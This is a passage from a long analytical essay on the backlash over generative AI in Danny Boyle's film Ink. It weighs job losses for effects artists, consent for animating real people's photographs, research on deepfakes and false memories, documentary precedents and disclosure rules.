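Hardly anyone has defended Boyle at length. Piwoński came closest, in his report for the Polish site gram.pl. He pointed out that the production had used AI mainly as an effects tool, and he worried that if any admission starts a row about AI in general, other film-makers will decide it is sensible to say nothing. He added that the same thing happens in video games. He was criticising the reaction, though, and didn't show that Boyle was right to use AI.

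Dark Horizons was relaxed about the AI footage. It described Boyle as "straight up" about the AI and found his afterthought about the mice amusing. Its tone was friendlier than Farley's, but it made no argument.

No other well-known director seems to have publicly defended Boyle. The Canadian Press quotes neither Pearce nor O'Connell, who were sitting beside him in Toronto. Netflix, StudioCanal and the unions that represent actors and film crews don't appear to have issued any statement about the AI.

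The festival's page credits Jake Green and Sean Power with the visual effects. They could probably answer most of the open questions, but they don't seem to have commented either.

The silence is poor evidence of either approval or anger. Distributors with a film to sell have good reason to let a row die down. Effects artists often sign confidentiality agreements and depend on directors and studios for their next job, so any who were upset might well have kept it private. A union might have seen no breach of its agreements, or had bigger disputes to deal with.

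Farley, speaking on behalf of effects artists, thought the production had wronged them. No effects artist has said so under their own name in the main coverage, which leaves a gap in the case against Boyle.

### How big was the backlash?

The documented backlash was fairly small. Farley, Zee and Martin, writing under their own names or regular pen names, objected to the use of AI. The Little White Lies reviewer disliked one shot. One person shouted in Toronto, and an unknown number of people jeered. There is no sign of an organised boycott, a petition or a festival dropping the film.

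The number of articles is a poor guide to how many people objected, because so many of them are about the same few minutes of video. TheWrap, Dark Horizons, GamesRadar+ and Radar Online all quoted the Vanity Fair interview. Tinney wrote on 12 September that Boyle had spoken in Venice "earlier in the week", although the press conference was ten days old. Dark Horizons had used nearly the same phrase when it was still true.

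Social media posts could change the estimate, but nobody seems to have counted them. Even a count would be hard to interpret, because people who are annoyed by AI have more reason to post about it than people who don't care, and one person can post many times. A proper survey of people who had seen the film or planned to would be much better evidence, but none seems to exist.

Dark Horizons summed up the reception at Venice as very good, and Criterion quoted Loayza in the New York Times calling the film a "frenzied joyride". But early reviewers like Kandil were writing before Boyle had confirmed the use of AI. Some of them may not have known about it, so their silence doesn't show that they were fine with it.

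The complaint lasted into December, when Martin, still angry, wrote that the AI had "plagued" the film's reputation since its first screening. That overstates the reaction in Venice, where one review mentioned the AI in parentheses and some people muttered about Thatcher. But Martin was reviewing the film for people about to buy tickets, and he thought they needed to know about the AI.

Boyle's casual mention of the mice drew so much attention partly because reporters were primed for a row about AI. Coming from a famous director, it was going to be a story that month however many people minded. Axios' *AI is entertainment's scarlet letter* (2026), published on 8 August, described the slightest hint of generative AI as "fast becoming a kiss of death" in creative circles. The article called this a purity test and warned that neither admitting nor denying AI use was sure to protect anyone. Farley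 introduced Boyle as "the latest filmmaker" to experiment with AI, and his page linked to stories about an all-AI film by the director of *District 9* and about Netflix using generative AI on 300 films and shows in 2026.

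## Did using AI take work from anyone?

Boyle is probably right that no actor lost work over the AI in *Ink*, but his claim leaves out effects artists, who had the most to lose. One of them may well have missed a few weeks of paid work on the mice. Nobody has shown that this happened, and figures for the wider industry are much stronger evidence that crews are short of work than of the cause.

### The actors

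According to Martin, the production used an impersonator and a stand-in for Thatcher. Without AI, one actress in a wig would have done both jobs. The AI version may therefore have employed one more performer, or the same number if the impersonator and the stand-in were the same woman.

Only one account mentions these performers. Most of Martin's review had already run in October under another critic's name, Simon Ramshaw, as ScreenAnarchy's *London 2026 Review* (2026), so the two reviews don't corroborate each other. Still, the detail helps Boyle, so a hostile reviewer would have had little reason to invent it.

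The number of performers hired also doesn't show what kind of job each one got. An actress playing Thatcher would have had her face on screen and a scene to show casting directors. A stand-in whose face is covered by a digital one gets neither and is usually paid less, though the fees on *Ink* aren't public. Even if Boyle is right that no actor went without work, one of them may have got a worse job than the role would once have offered.

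The production could also have hired two lookalikes to pose as the Krays, but keeping the photographs as still images would have cost almost nothing, so it is hard to believe that two actors lost work.

### The effects artists

Using AI for the mice is more likely to have taken work from someone. Without it, Boyle would probably have ordered CGI mice, as he had long done with animals, and an effects company would have paid people to make them.

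The amount of work was probably small for a feature film, though even a few weeks matters a good deal to a freelancer who hasn't worked since the spring. Suppose, for illustration, that a CGI mouse takes 15 artist-days to build and that each of four shots then takes five days of animation, lighting and compositing, for a total of 35 days. With AI, generating the clips and fitting them into the film might take two days a shot, or eight in all. The difference is 27 days, a little over five weeks for one person, but the real figure could easily be half or double that.

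The production's records could answer most of this question. Effects companies normally bid for work shot by shot, with an estimate of the labour. If the producers ever asked for a price on CGI mice, that bid would show how much work was on offer, and the final effects budget would show how much of it remained after they chose AI. The producers would also have to say whether they would have paid the higher price for the shots or dropped them. None of this information is public. If the film's regular effects artists made the AI shots, they may have kept the job but spent fewer days on it.

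Farley bet that the production had not compensated any effects artists. That is probably true, because film-makers don't normally pay people for work they never commissioned, but it doesn't settle whether they should.

### What effects artists say about AI

*The Limits of Disruption*, by Narayan, Nairn and colleagues, is the most detailed recent study of effects artists. They interviewed 15 artists credited on Hollywood blockbusters and looked for recurring themes in the interviews and in 26 news articles from January to June 2025.

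The artists mostly used AI to try out ideas early on, and it rarely produced the finished picture. Senior people in the news articles talked about automating rotoscoping, the tedious job of tracing a figure frame by frame to separate it from the background, but junior artists were still doing it by hand. One of them, whom the researchers call Jeremy, had heard that juniors wouldn't need to do it any more, "and then I look at my day and I'm still rotoing". Another artist, Isabelle, thought AI could do about 75% of a rotoscoping job, leaving a skilled person to finish it.

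The artists had practical reasons for keeping AI out of finished shots. One said that her tools worked best at low resolution and lost colour information. Another tested AI for replacing faces and got a slightly different face in each shot. A third described traditional artists rebuilding AI concepts from scratch, which added work later.

This is reassuring about early 2025, but less so about *Ink*. Its AI shots avoid most of the difficulties the artists described. An old photograph is grainy anyway, audiences wouldn't recognise a mouse's face from one shot to the next, and Thatcher is on screen for only a few seconds in a dream. AI could most easily replace an artist on short, self-contained shots like these. The tools have also improved since the interviews.

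Interviews with fifteen people can't show how common job losses are, and the researchers don't claim that they do. They struggled to recruit even that many, because artists worried that their frustration and weariness with conditions in the industry would bias their answers. So the interviews may have missed some of the people in the worst position.

In June 2025, the British Film Institute (BFI) and the research network CoSTAR published a report on AI in the screen sector. They listed technical effects work among the tasks that software can now automate, and warned that junior and entry-level jobs were especially exposed. They also expected new jobs for people who can build and supervise AI systems. According to the BFI's *AI in the screen sector and beyond*, the report drew on existing data, interviews with experts and industry surveys. It assesses what might happen to jobs but doesn't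 count those already lost.

It would help to ask people whether they have lost work to AI, as the Association of Illustrators did in a 2026 survey. Of the 549 British illustrators who responded, 46% said they had lost a job because a client used generative AI, up from 32% in 2025, according to the Chinese newspaper 新京报's article *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026). Another 36% said clients had asked them to copy, alter or redraw AI images. The survey isn't perfect, since people who have lost work have more reason to answer and clients don't always explain why they went elsewhere, but a 14-point rise in a year is hard to dismiss.

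The comparison with illustrators is worrying for effects artists, but it isn't exact. A client who wants a single picture can replace an illustrator with a subscription to an AI image generator. An effects artist usually works on one stage of a shot, which has to match hundreds of others and go through weeks of revisions from the director. Animating a photograph for *Ink* is closer to an illustrator's work than most effects work is.

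### Other reasons for the shortage of work

British crews are short of work. Considine (2026), in *ScreenSkills, 4Skills report*, summarises a study by Ampere Analysis for the training body ScreenSkills and Channel 4's training programme. The study estimates that about 250,000 people worked behind the scenes in 2025, at 50–55% of their capacity, down from 80–90% in 2022. The article's headline, "50% workforce unemployed", is wrong because someone who works every other month is at half capacity but isn't unemployed all year.

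Generative AI can't be the main reason for a fall that large. The estimate covers effects artists, but also electricians, costume makers and drivers, whose work image generators had hardly affected by 2025. There were fewer productions to work on. The same study, which drew on 13,765 titles, found that the number of British films and programmes fell by 13% between 2022 and 2025, as Screen Daily also reported. Films fell by 8%, scripted television commissions by 15% and streaming commissions by 25%.

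The 13% fall doesn't fully explain the drop in capacity either. Taking the middle of each range, capacity fell by 38%, from 85% to 52.5%. If each title had needed as much labour as before, the workforce would have had to grow by about 40% to cause that drop. Training schemes and the boom after the pandemic brought people in, but probably not that many. The loss of expensive streaming shows, which employ far more people than a cheap panel show, must account for some of the rest. AI could account for part of what remains, but the figures don't show that it did.

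Union surveys also identify causes of unemployment other than AI. A 2025 survey by Bectu, which represents British screen crews, named the 2023 Hollywood strikes as a major cause, according to Kidscreen's *Close to half of the UK's TV industry is out of work*. On AI, Bectu (2025) predicted that freelancers "will feel the effects most keenly". VFX Voice's *Entering 2026, VFX/Animation Industry Balances Uncertainty and Opportunity* (2026) lists the pandemic, the strikes and the collapse of Technicolor, which owned the effects studio MPC, as problems for effects companies. Technicolor's failure in early 2025 put thousands of people out of work within weeks, which makes any before-and-after comparison of effects jobs very hard to interpret.

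American figures have the same problem. Wilkins (2026), in *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*, reported that the United States had lost 200,000 creative and media jobs since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The timing suggests AI played a part, but streaming companies were also cutting back by then, and the strikes followed within months. Los Angeles County has lost more than a quarter of its film and television jobs since 2022, according to Duke University's technology policy site, but much of that work may have moved elsewhere or disappeared for reasons other than AI. ProdPro's *2026 TV & Film Outlook Report* found that spending on productions with budgets of $40 million or more fell by 20% in the United States in 2025 and rose by 15% in Britain. Producers in both countries could buy the same AI tools, so AI is a poor explanation for the difference.

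There are some signs of growth. The 2025 edition of the Visual Effects and Animation World Atlas reported that the global workforce grew 1% in a year, according to the broadcasting trade body IBC. The figure counts people, not hours or pay, and would not show whether jobs had moved from London to cheaper cities. In Britain, visual effects supervisors are among the roles that employers find hardest to fill, according to IBC's summary of research for ScreenSkills' *Powering Production* (2026).

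Juniors could be losing work to AI even while supervisors are in short supply. Supervisors start out on small jobs, such as cleaning up a shot or animating an old photograph. If AI takes those jobs first, the damage may not appear in employment figures for years, and then it would look like a skills shortage.

### The Eternaut

*The Eternaut* (2025), an Argentine science-fiction series from Netflix, includes a sequence of a building collapsing in Buenos Aires. Netflix's co-chief executive Ted Sarandos told investors in July 2025 that a team using AI had completed the sequence ten times faster than it could have with traditional effects tools. He said it was the first finished generative AI footage in a Netflix series or film, and that the series could not have afforded the sequence using traditional methods.

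Those two claims have opposite implications for jobs. If the collapse would have taken 200 artist-days by the usual methods and AI cut that to 20, then effects artists lost 180 days of work. But if the series could never have paid for 200 days, the realistic alternative was a cheaper scene with no collapse, and AI created 20 days of work that wouldn't otherwise have existed. (The numbers are invented. Netflix spoke only of speed, and a sequence can be finished sooner without a matching cut in paid hours.)

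Sarandos had an incentive to tell investors that AI both saved money and helped creatively, and no outsider has checked either claim. The claim about affordability is still believable, because Argentine television has smaller budgets than Hollywood and many scripts lose their most expensive scenes before filming starts.

He made a similar case for the Mexican film *Pedro Páramo* (2024), which used AI to make actors look younger. According to Narayan and colleagues, he said its entire budget was about as large as the effects costs of *The Irishman* (2019), which did the same with older methods. The makers of *Pedro Páramo* were never going to spend that much on effects, so it makes little sense to count the difference as lost wages. But without AI they might have cast younger actors in some scenes, so a new effects shot can take work from people outside the effects department.

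Over the whole industry, the outcome depends on how many more shots people order when the price falls. Total work is the number of shots multiplied by the hours each one takes:

H = N × h

If h falls to a tenth, N has to rise tenfold to keep H the same. If AI did three-quarters of the work on each shot, as Isabelle suggested for rotoscoping, N would have to quadruple. Narayan and colleagues quote Christopher Nichols of the software company Chaos, who expects "fewer artists per project but more projects in general". Fewer artists per project is plausible, but the British figures to 2025 show fewer projects. Cheaper effects can't do much to reverse that if broadcasters and streaming services are cutting back for other reasons.

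*Ink* probably contains both kinds of shot. AI seems to have reduced the hours needed for the mice, while the moving photographs seem more like shots the film would otherwise have gone without. But the film was hard to finance, so CGI mice might have been cut early to save money.

### Consent and pay

Actors have much better protection against AI than effects artists do, which may be why Boyle talked only about actors. In the contract that ended its 2023 strike, the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA won detailed rules on digital replicas (computer-made likenesses or voices of real people). The contract ran until 30 June 2026, so it was in force when Boyle shot *Ink* in the autumn of 2025.

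Under its terms, a producer who scans an actor during a job must get the actor's consent and give a reasonably specific description of what the replica will do. If the replica then performs a scene in the same film, the producer pays the actor for the days the scene would have taken in person. A producer who builds a replica from existing footage, without the actor taking part, must get consent and negotiate a fee, which has no fixed minimum. If the performer has died, whoever controls the estate must consent. There are exceptions for biographical and historical works that American free speech law would protect.

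A British shoot would normally come under an agreement with the actors' union Equity. When Boyle was filming, Equity was still negotiating AI terms with the producers' association Pact, and wanted explicit consent and payment for digital scans and replicas. In an indicative ballot that December, almost all the members who voted said they were prepared to refuse scanning on set to secure those terms.

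These rules would have done little for the performers in *Ink*. The rules on replicas protect the person depicted, and the digital likeness in the film is of Thatcher, who was never a union actor. The stand-in and the impersonator were paid for ordinary performances. Boyle's view that film-makers should pay the actors they replace is still close to the principle behind the SAG-AFTRA contract, under which performers don't lose money when a machine does the scene.

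An effects artist has no equivalent claim. The actors' rules depend on identity, and an animated mouse isn't a likeness of the artist who made it. The artist's employer or the production normally owns the finished work. Narayan and colleagues describe the effects sector as largely non-union, with short contracts, heavy outsourcing and fierce competition between companies, so in most places artists have no union to negotiate similar rules.

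According to Duke University, the American crew union IATSE accepted AI as a tool for its members in 2023, as long as it doesn't take away their jobs. Duke also notes that copyright may help stop others from training AI on an artist's work, but it doesn't stop a producer from replacing the artist. A rule modelled on the actors' contract would be hard to write. A producer who scans an actor knows whom to pay, but if an AI-generated mouse saves 27 days of labour that no one had been hired to do, any of several thousand artists could claim to have missed out on the work.

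### Whose work did the model learn from?

Effects artists might have a claim even if they would never have been hired for *Ink*, because the training data behind a generated mouse probably includes photographs, drawings and effects shots by people who never agreed to this use.

The BFI says developers trained today's leading models on vast amounts of copyrighted work without permission, including scripts from more than 130,000 films and television programmes. It warns that the resulting tools can compete with the people whose work went into them. In the foreword to a report that The Stage covered, the film-maker and peer Beeban Kidron accused the British government of presiding over "one of the greatest acts of theft in modern history". The report calls for the law to require consent and fair payment.

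AI companies generally reply that a model learns patterns from pictures without storing them, much as an art student does, and that the law permits this. They have had some success in court. In June 2025, an American federal judge ruled that training Anthropic's models on books it had bought was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated ones was not. That November, the High Court in London ruled that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. Getty had already dropped its claim about the training because it couldn't show that the training had taken place in Britain.

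The comparison with an art student is weaker than it sounds, because a student takes years to become a competitor and then competes as one person, while a model can produce mice for every film in production at once. Even if training is lawful, artists can reasonably object to it. Film companies seem to share this objection when the work is their own. Major studios have sued the image generator Midjourney for copyright infringement.

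Licensing is a more practical answer. The BFI counted 79 licensing deals for AI training worldwide between March 2023 and February 2025, and wants Britain to become a leading market for them. Narayan and colleagues report that some effects artists already avoid the problem by training small tools on their own shots, and that several interviewees kept clients' material out of public models. But a licence doesn't guarantee that artists benefit, because the money goes to the copyright owner, which for an effects shot is usually a studio.

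How far the objection applies to *Ink* depends on which program the artists used. It applies in full if they used a general video model trained on material from across the internet. If the model was trained only on licensed footage, most of the complaint about consent disappears, but the complaint about jobs remains. The artists may have made the Thatcher shot with a face-replacement tool trained mainly on archive pictures of her, in which case news photographers and broadcasters would have a grievance, rather than effects artists. The film-makers could have used a different program for each of the three shots.

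## Is it misleading or unfair to make photographs of real people move?

The animated photographs in *Ink* probably put nobody out of work, but they raise a problem that the mice don't, because they show real people making invented movements generated by software. Critics of such footage complain that viewers may mistake it for archive film, that the dead can't agree to it, and that it doesn't belong in a film about dishonest newspapers. In this case, the footage seems unlikely to deceive anyone about history. The consent objection is stronger for private people than for politicians and gangsters. The charge of contradiction is mostly unfair to what Boyle said in Venice, but it has some merit when applied to the photographs.

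### Can viewers tell?

People are fairly good at spotting an animated still when asked to look for one. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 36 short, silent clips, half of them real, to 87 people who did not work with AI, computer graphics or video, and asked whether each clip was real or AI-generated. The viewers identified 79% of the clips made from a still picture, but only 43% of those made from a text description. The rate for animated stills varied little by subject, from about 75% to 83% across historical scenes, film scenes and landscapes.

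The 79% slightly overstates how well viewers could detect AI. They also called 36% of the real clips AI, so some of their correct answers came from general suspicion. The experiment included only six animated stills, two of them historical. The researchers made the text-based clips with Google's Veo 3 and the rest with other models, so the stills may have been easier to detect because the software was worse. Newer models would probably fool more people.

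A cinema audience also has a harder task than the participants, who knew that some clips might be AI and could replay each one as often as they liked. Someone watching *Ink* sees the shots once, for a few seconds, in a very fast film. Zee missed the AI shots, but Martin noticed them, and a viewer who already knows a photograph will realise at once that it used to be still.

*Ink* also contains genuine archive footage, and viewers who learn that AI generated some of the old pictures may start to doubt the real ones.

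### What the memory experiments found

A viewer could also spot the trick and still misremember the picture later. *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this, with 200 people in the United States. The researchers included Elizabeth Loftus, the psychologist who pioneered the study of false memories.

Everyone first spent two minutes looking through 24 photographs, which included holiday pictures, politicians and archive material, and then played Pac-Man for two minutes. Next, each person saw a second set of pictures, which depended on their group. There were four groups of 50:

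- One group saw the same photographs again.
- Another saw a set in which the researchers had used AI to alter 12 of the 24, for example by adding a military vehicle or changing a woman's expression.
- The other two groups saw five-second videos that an image-to-video model had made, either from the original photographs or from the altered set.

Finally, everyone answered questions about the original photographs, such as whether the bride had been smiling, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers counted a wrong answer as a false memory and an "unsure" as neither right nor wrong. The main results cover the 12 photographs that they altered for some of the groups:

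| What the group saw second | False memories out of 12 | Compared with the first group | Confidence in them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same photographs | 2.3 | – | 4.5 |
| Videos of the same photographs | 2.8 | 1.25 times | 4.4 |
| Altered photographs | 3.8 | 1.67 times | 5.0 |
| Videos of altered photographs | 4.6 | 2.05 times | 5.4 |

The finding that AI video doubled false memories comes from the last row. *Ink* is closer to the second row, because nobody has reported that the film-makers changed what was in the Kray photographs before animating them. People in the second-row group averaged about half an error more than those who saw the stills twice, a difference that Pataranutaporn and colleagues report was not significant. The published averages and spreads are compatible with anything from 2 percentage points fewer false memories to 11 points more. Animation alone could therefore be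 harmless or moderately harmful, and the experiment was too small to determine which.

Most of the harm came from altering the photographs. Animating the altered photographs raised the count from 3.8 to 4.6. The researchers don't report that increase as significant either, but people who saw the videos got significantly fewer answers right.

The test also measured how well people remembered details of a picture, whereas the worry about *Ink* is that viewers will believe they have seen real film of the Krays. Someone could believe that even if they remembered the twins' suits and haircuts perfectly. The participants had also looked at each original a few minutes earlier, so the experiment shows how a new picture interferes with an existing memory. A 25-year-old who has never seen the Krays has no such memory, and their first idea of how Ronnie Kray held his head may come from generated movement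 rather than real film. Nobody seems to have run an experiment that puts an animated photograph into a drama and asks viewers a week later whether they had seen archive film.

Research suggests that deepfake videos are no more likely than text to create false memories. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies, two of which dealt with memory. In both, deepfakes created false memories at about the same rate as plain text. One of the two, *Face/Off* (Murphy, Ching and colleagues, 2023), showed 436 people clips from film remakes that don't exist, such as *The Matrix* with Will Smith in the lead. The average false memory rate was 49%.

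The review's search ended in April 2024, before *Synthetic Human Memories* came out, and none of its 22 studies followed up with participants later. Still, if words plant false memories as easily as moving faces do, the script of *Ink* is a bigger risk to viewers' understanding of history than the Kray photographs are. The cutaway to the twins hints that they may have scarred Lamb, and two still photographs would have suggested the same thing. The film takes a far greater liberty in giving Lamb, a real man, an affair with the fictional Jules Davies than in making a gangster turn his head. Zee describes Davies as an amalgamation of women who worked on Fleet Street.

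### Does it help to tell people?

Telling people that a video is fake helps, but less than one might hope. Pataranutaporn and colleagues put an "AI-enhanced" label on their pictures and still found that people formed false memories. But every group saw a label, so they couldn't measure how much it helped.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested warnings in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, participants watched a deepfake the researchers had made, which looked like a secret recording of a fictional local official, John Carter, admitting to a bribe. They then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty).

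In the second experiment, people who got no warning gave an average rating of 2.14. The average was 0.62 among people who read beforehand that this particular video was a deepfake, and 0.73 among those who got a general reminder that deepfakes exist. A comparison group, who watched a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession, gave an average of −0.29. The specific warning therefore removed much of the video's influence but not all of it, even among people who said they believed the warning. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026) describes two more experiments in which a specific warning only partly reduced the effect on judgements of guilt.

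Another possible explanation, which Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge, is that participants treated the video as a clue about the plot, because Carter existed only in the researchers' story. Someone who reads in a novel that a character's confession was forged may still suspect that the character did it.

That ambiguity makes the experiments an awkward guide to news videos, but people watching a drama are in a fairly similar position. The experiments suggest that a credit at the end of *Ink* would not undo whatever impression the shots had made, especially as the warnings in the experiments came before the video. But the impression in *Ink* is much weaker, because the moving Krays, as far as anyone has described them, don't confess to a crime as Carter appears to.

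### Why documentaries are different

Audiences don't expect every picture in a drama to be a record of real events. They know that O'Connell isn't Lamb and that nobody filmed the dinner where Murdoch offered Lamb the job. In a documentary, they generally assume that footage that looks old is authentic unless told otherwise.

The row over *Roadrunner* (2021) shows what can happen when a film-maker breaks that assumption. Morgan Neville's documentary is about the chef and broadcaster Anthony Bourdain, who died in 2018. In one scene, a friend starts reading aloud an email from Bourdain, and the voice changes to Bourdain's. According to Pixel Envy's *‘Roadrunner’ Contains Undisclosed Generated Re-Creations of Anthony Bourdain’s Voice*, the New Yorker writer Helen Rosner asked Neville how he had found a recording of Bourdain reading his own email. Neville had used AI to generate the voice for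 that line and two others.

He told Rosner that viewers wouldn't know what the other lines were, and joked that "we can have a documentary-ethics panel about it later". Most reviewers had already filed their reviews by then. In The Forward's *The dangerous disrespect of making Anthony Bourdain speak from the dead*, one critic recalled wondering whether the voice was a reconstruction and wrote, after learning the truth, "I was duped".

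Neville had a reasonable defence. University of Virginia's *Parts Unknown*, which sets out both sides of the dispute, points out that Bourdain had written the words himself in that email. According to Webb's *Wait, The New Anthony Bourdain Documentary Deepfaked His Voice?*, Neville also said he had asked people close to Bourdain, who told him that "Tony would have been cool with that". Ottavia Busia, who had separated from Bourdain before his death, publicly denied having said this.

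According to Webb, Neville's film contains about 45 seconds of synthetic voice, which is similar to Boyle's 30 seconds of AI footage. Neville invented less than Boyle in one way, since he started from Bourdain's actual words, whereas a photograph doesn't record how the Krays moved. Yet the complaint about deception is stronger against Neville, because his audience had good reason to think they were hearing a recording, and he treated their inability to tell as a point in his favour. Boyle's production mentioned AI in the credits, and Boyle answered when an interviewer asked about it.

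The fullest advice for film-makers in Neville's position comes from the Archival Producers Alliance, a group founded in 2023 by people who find and check old material for documentaries. Its members had begun to see AI-generated "historical" voices and pictures that audiences would take for authentic. In an open letter, *New Documentary Filmmaker Group Calls for Industry to Establish AI Guidelines*, they also objected to film-makers generating images of people and events when real ones were available.

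The alliance later published guidelines, which its directors describe in PBS's *Archival Producers Alliance Develops Guidelines for AI Use in Documentaries*. The alliance accepts that AI might help to tell the stories of people whom nobody filmed, and doesn't ask for a ban. It advises filmmakers to put a temporary watermark on generated material during editing, so that nobody on the production mistakes it for real material, and to keep a list of every AI element with its prompt, software version and place in the film. It also strongly advises telling the audience, for instance through a caption, the narration or a statement at the start.

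Their comparison with re-enactments is useful for *Ink*. They ask film-makers to be as careful about accuracy with generated images as with traditional re-creations. But they think AI carries a greater risk, because it takes so little time and money, and because a generated image can spread from one film to the internet and other films, "forever muddying the historical record".

That last worry applies to dramas too. A clip of O'Connell as Lamb will still look like an actor in a film if someone posts it online without a caption, but a few seconds of the Krays, with suitable grain, could easily end up in somebody's video about the history of the East End. The alliance wrote its guidance for documentaries, but Squire (2025) says in *Spotlight on Work of the Archival Producers Alliance* that its advice on transparency also applies to scripted projects.

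*Ink* is a drama that borrows some of a documentary's authority. When a film cuts from actors to grainy old footage, the audience reasonably assumes the footage is real. This can lead viewers to trust an animated photograph more than they should. Film-makers who want movement could avoid this problem by making it so stylised that nobody could mistake it for real footage.

### The dead and their faces

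Ronnie Kray died in 1995, Reggie in 2000 and Thatcher in 2013, so none of them could agree to appear in *Ink*. But makers of dramas about real people don't normally wait for permission, even from the living. Pearce told reporters in Venice that he had been in touch with Murdoch's daughter Elisabeth, who said her father was "very happy" with the casting, according to Screen Daily. This was a courtesy, and Murdoch had not seen the film. Graham said a writer needs access to such people for research but must also keep his independence. If consent were compulsory, powerful people could block any film that criticised them, and after their deaths their heirs could do the same.

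Anyone who accepts Pearce as Murdoch but objects to the AI Thatcher therefore needs a reason to treat a generated likeness differently from a performance. In Lamb's dream, an actress could play Thatcher with a wig and a handbag, an impersonator could wear prosthetics that hide most of her own face, or software could put Thatcher's face on a stand-in.

There is a good case for treating the three scenes alike. All of them are invented, since Thatcher never walked into Lamb's dream. Any damage to her reputation depends on what the character says and does, which could be the same in all three. All three also rely on pictures of her, because the actress studies old interviews and the make-up artist copies photographs. AI is not always the most deceptive method either, since good prosthetics can be more convincing than a bad deepfake, and Martin thought this deepfake was very bad.

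Documentary makers have used impersonation too. Steve James, the director of *Hoop Dreams*, had not yet seen *Roadrunner* when he called the decision to fake Bourdain's voice "troublesome and scary", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *‘Roadrunner’ uses AI for Bourdain soundalike*. He asked, "Why not just let the guy reading the email keep reading the email?" Yet in *Life Itself* (2014), James's documentary about the critic Roger Ebert, the voice actor Stephen Stanton read from Ebert's memoir in a close imitation of Ebert. A listener who didn't know about Stanton could have mistaken his voice for Ebert's, as the audience of *Roadrunner* mistook the AI voice for Bourdain's.

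One argument against treating an actor's performance and a generated face alike is that viewers can recognize a performance as an interpretation. When Streep plays Thatcher, viewers know they are watching Streep's idea of her, which they can dispute and Streep can be asked to defend. A generated face hides the interpreter, so an invented expression looks like Thatcher's own. Face-replacement software also builds its result from pictures of Thatcher, which makes it closer to a puppet of her than to the portrait an actress creates.

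Many people seem to feel that a real face is special. In *I'm happy even though it's not real*, Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people in Australia to edit their own photographs with AI. The participants changed backgrounds freely but found edits unacceptable if they affected a person's identity, and treated faces as the most sensitive part. Ching and colleagues describe an experiment by Lu and Chu, who showed people deepfakes of supposedly dead victims supporting causes related to how they had died. Viewers found these "digital resurrections" disrespectful and became less supportive of the causes.

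These findings show that the unease is common, but not that it is justified. The twelve people who edited family pictures were also protecting the faces of people they loved. Making a dead victim campaign is much more presumptuous than making a politician appear in a dream, because it uses the victim's authority to support a real cause.

The dead can't be embarrassed, so the objection has to rest on something that outlasts them, such as their reputation, their relatives' feelings or the accuracy of the historical record. Concern for reputation gives little reason to treat AI footage differently from an actor's performance. Concern for the historical record does give a reason, but only if viewers might think the shot is real, and hardly anyone would treat a dream as historical evidence. Relatives may well mind seeing the real face more than an actress's, though there seem to be no reports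 that the production consulted the Thatcher or Kray families, or that either has complained.

On these grounds the Thatcher shot is easier to defend than the Kray photographs, even though critics mocked it more. If Martin's account is right, a stand-in performed the movements and an impersonator supplied the voice, so the result is close to an impersonator in elaborate make-up. Nobody performed the Krays; a program generated their movements, and somebody on the production chose a version. The twins also appear as themselves in what look like historical pictures, rather than as figures in someone's dream.

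The stakes are still low, because the Krays were notorious criminals who courted photographers. Muriel McKay, the kidnap victim, would be a harder case. Nobody has reported that *Ink* animates a photograph of her, but imagine if it showed her smiling at the camera for three seconds. She was a private person, known mainly because of a crime, and her family spent decades searching for her remains. Many people who would accept an actress playing her would find the smile hard to bear, even with a caption explaining that it was AI. The caption would prevent deception, but it wouldn't justify using her face.

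Consent is easier to get when the person is alive. Squire describes a documentary, *On Top*, whose director, Haley Watson, wanted her subject, Jaime, to read from old diaries. Hormone treatment had since changed Jaime's voice. Jaime recorded the passages, and an AI tool trained on older clips converted the recording into their earlier voice while keeping the inflections of the new reading. Jaime took part throughout and could have objected at any stage. Boyle spoke of bringing old photographs "to life", as Murphy reported for TheWrap, and Neville similarly spoke of making Bourdain's words "come alive", but the Krays and Bourdain were dead and could not object that the result was nothing like them.

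### A film about bad journalism

Boyle's warning about AI in Venice is consistent with his defense of it at Telluride. He had warned about AI replacing reporters and teachers, and animating a photograph replaces neither. Similarly, a doctor can oppose letting AI diagnose patients and still use it to type up notes.

The two positions are connected in one way. If the production paid a large technology company for its AI tools, it gave business to an industry whose power worries Boyle, though the sum would have been trivial to such a company.

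That answers the charge of hypocrisy but not Zee's objection that a tool people use to spread misinformation is a strange choice for a film about the decline of news. As a general rule, this would exclude too much, because people also spread misinformation with cameras and editing software, which any film on the subject needs. The mice also don't misinform anyone.

Zee has a better case against the photographs. In Martin's summary, Lamb's newspaper is committed to "not quite the whole truth, but the LOUD truth". Animating a still photograph because movement holds viewers' attention better is a small example of the same habit. A newspaper that published the clip as footage of the Krays would deserve to lose its readers' trust.

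A defender could say that *Ink* uses tabloid tricks on purpose. Boyle said in Venice that he wanted viewers to enjoy themselves because "it was important to us that the audience felt complicit". The moving photographs of the Krays might be another tabloid thrill that viewers enjoy and later feel uneasy about. But people can't feel complicit in a trick they haven't noticed, and Zee hadn't noticed this one. Boyle doesn't seem to have defended the shots this way himself.

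Zee also saw an irony in the closing montage, where the film-makers tell the audience on screen that they wanted to include footage from Murdoch's Fox News but couldn't. They could have disclosed what they did with the Kray photographs in the same way.

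## Did any rule limit the use or require disclosure?

No rule that clearly applied to *Ink* banned its AI shots. The main film awards accept generative AI within limits that the film seems to meet comfortably, and Netflix's stricter guidance is for productions made for Netflix. The European Union's AI Act probably required the film-makers to tell European audiences about at least one of the three uses, and the mention in the credits may satisfy that requirement. An on-screen note about the Kray photographs would have gone further than most of these rules require. The least certain legal point is whether the production had permission to use the photographs in this way.

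Most of these rules concern private disclosure to a company or an awards committee. A film could comply with nearly all of them without telling its viewers that it used AI.

### Netflix's guidance

Netflix published its guidance on generative AI in August 2025, shortly before Boyle started filming. Kidscreen's *Netflix publishes a policy for GenAI in content production* (2025) describes the guidance as requiring producers to disclose every use, but they disclose to Netflix rather than to viewers.

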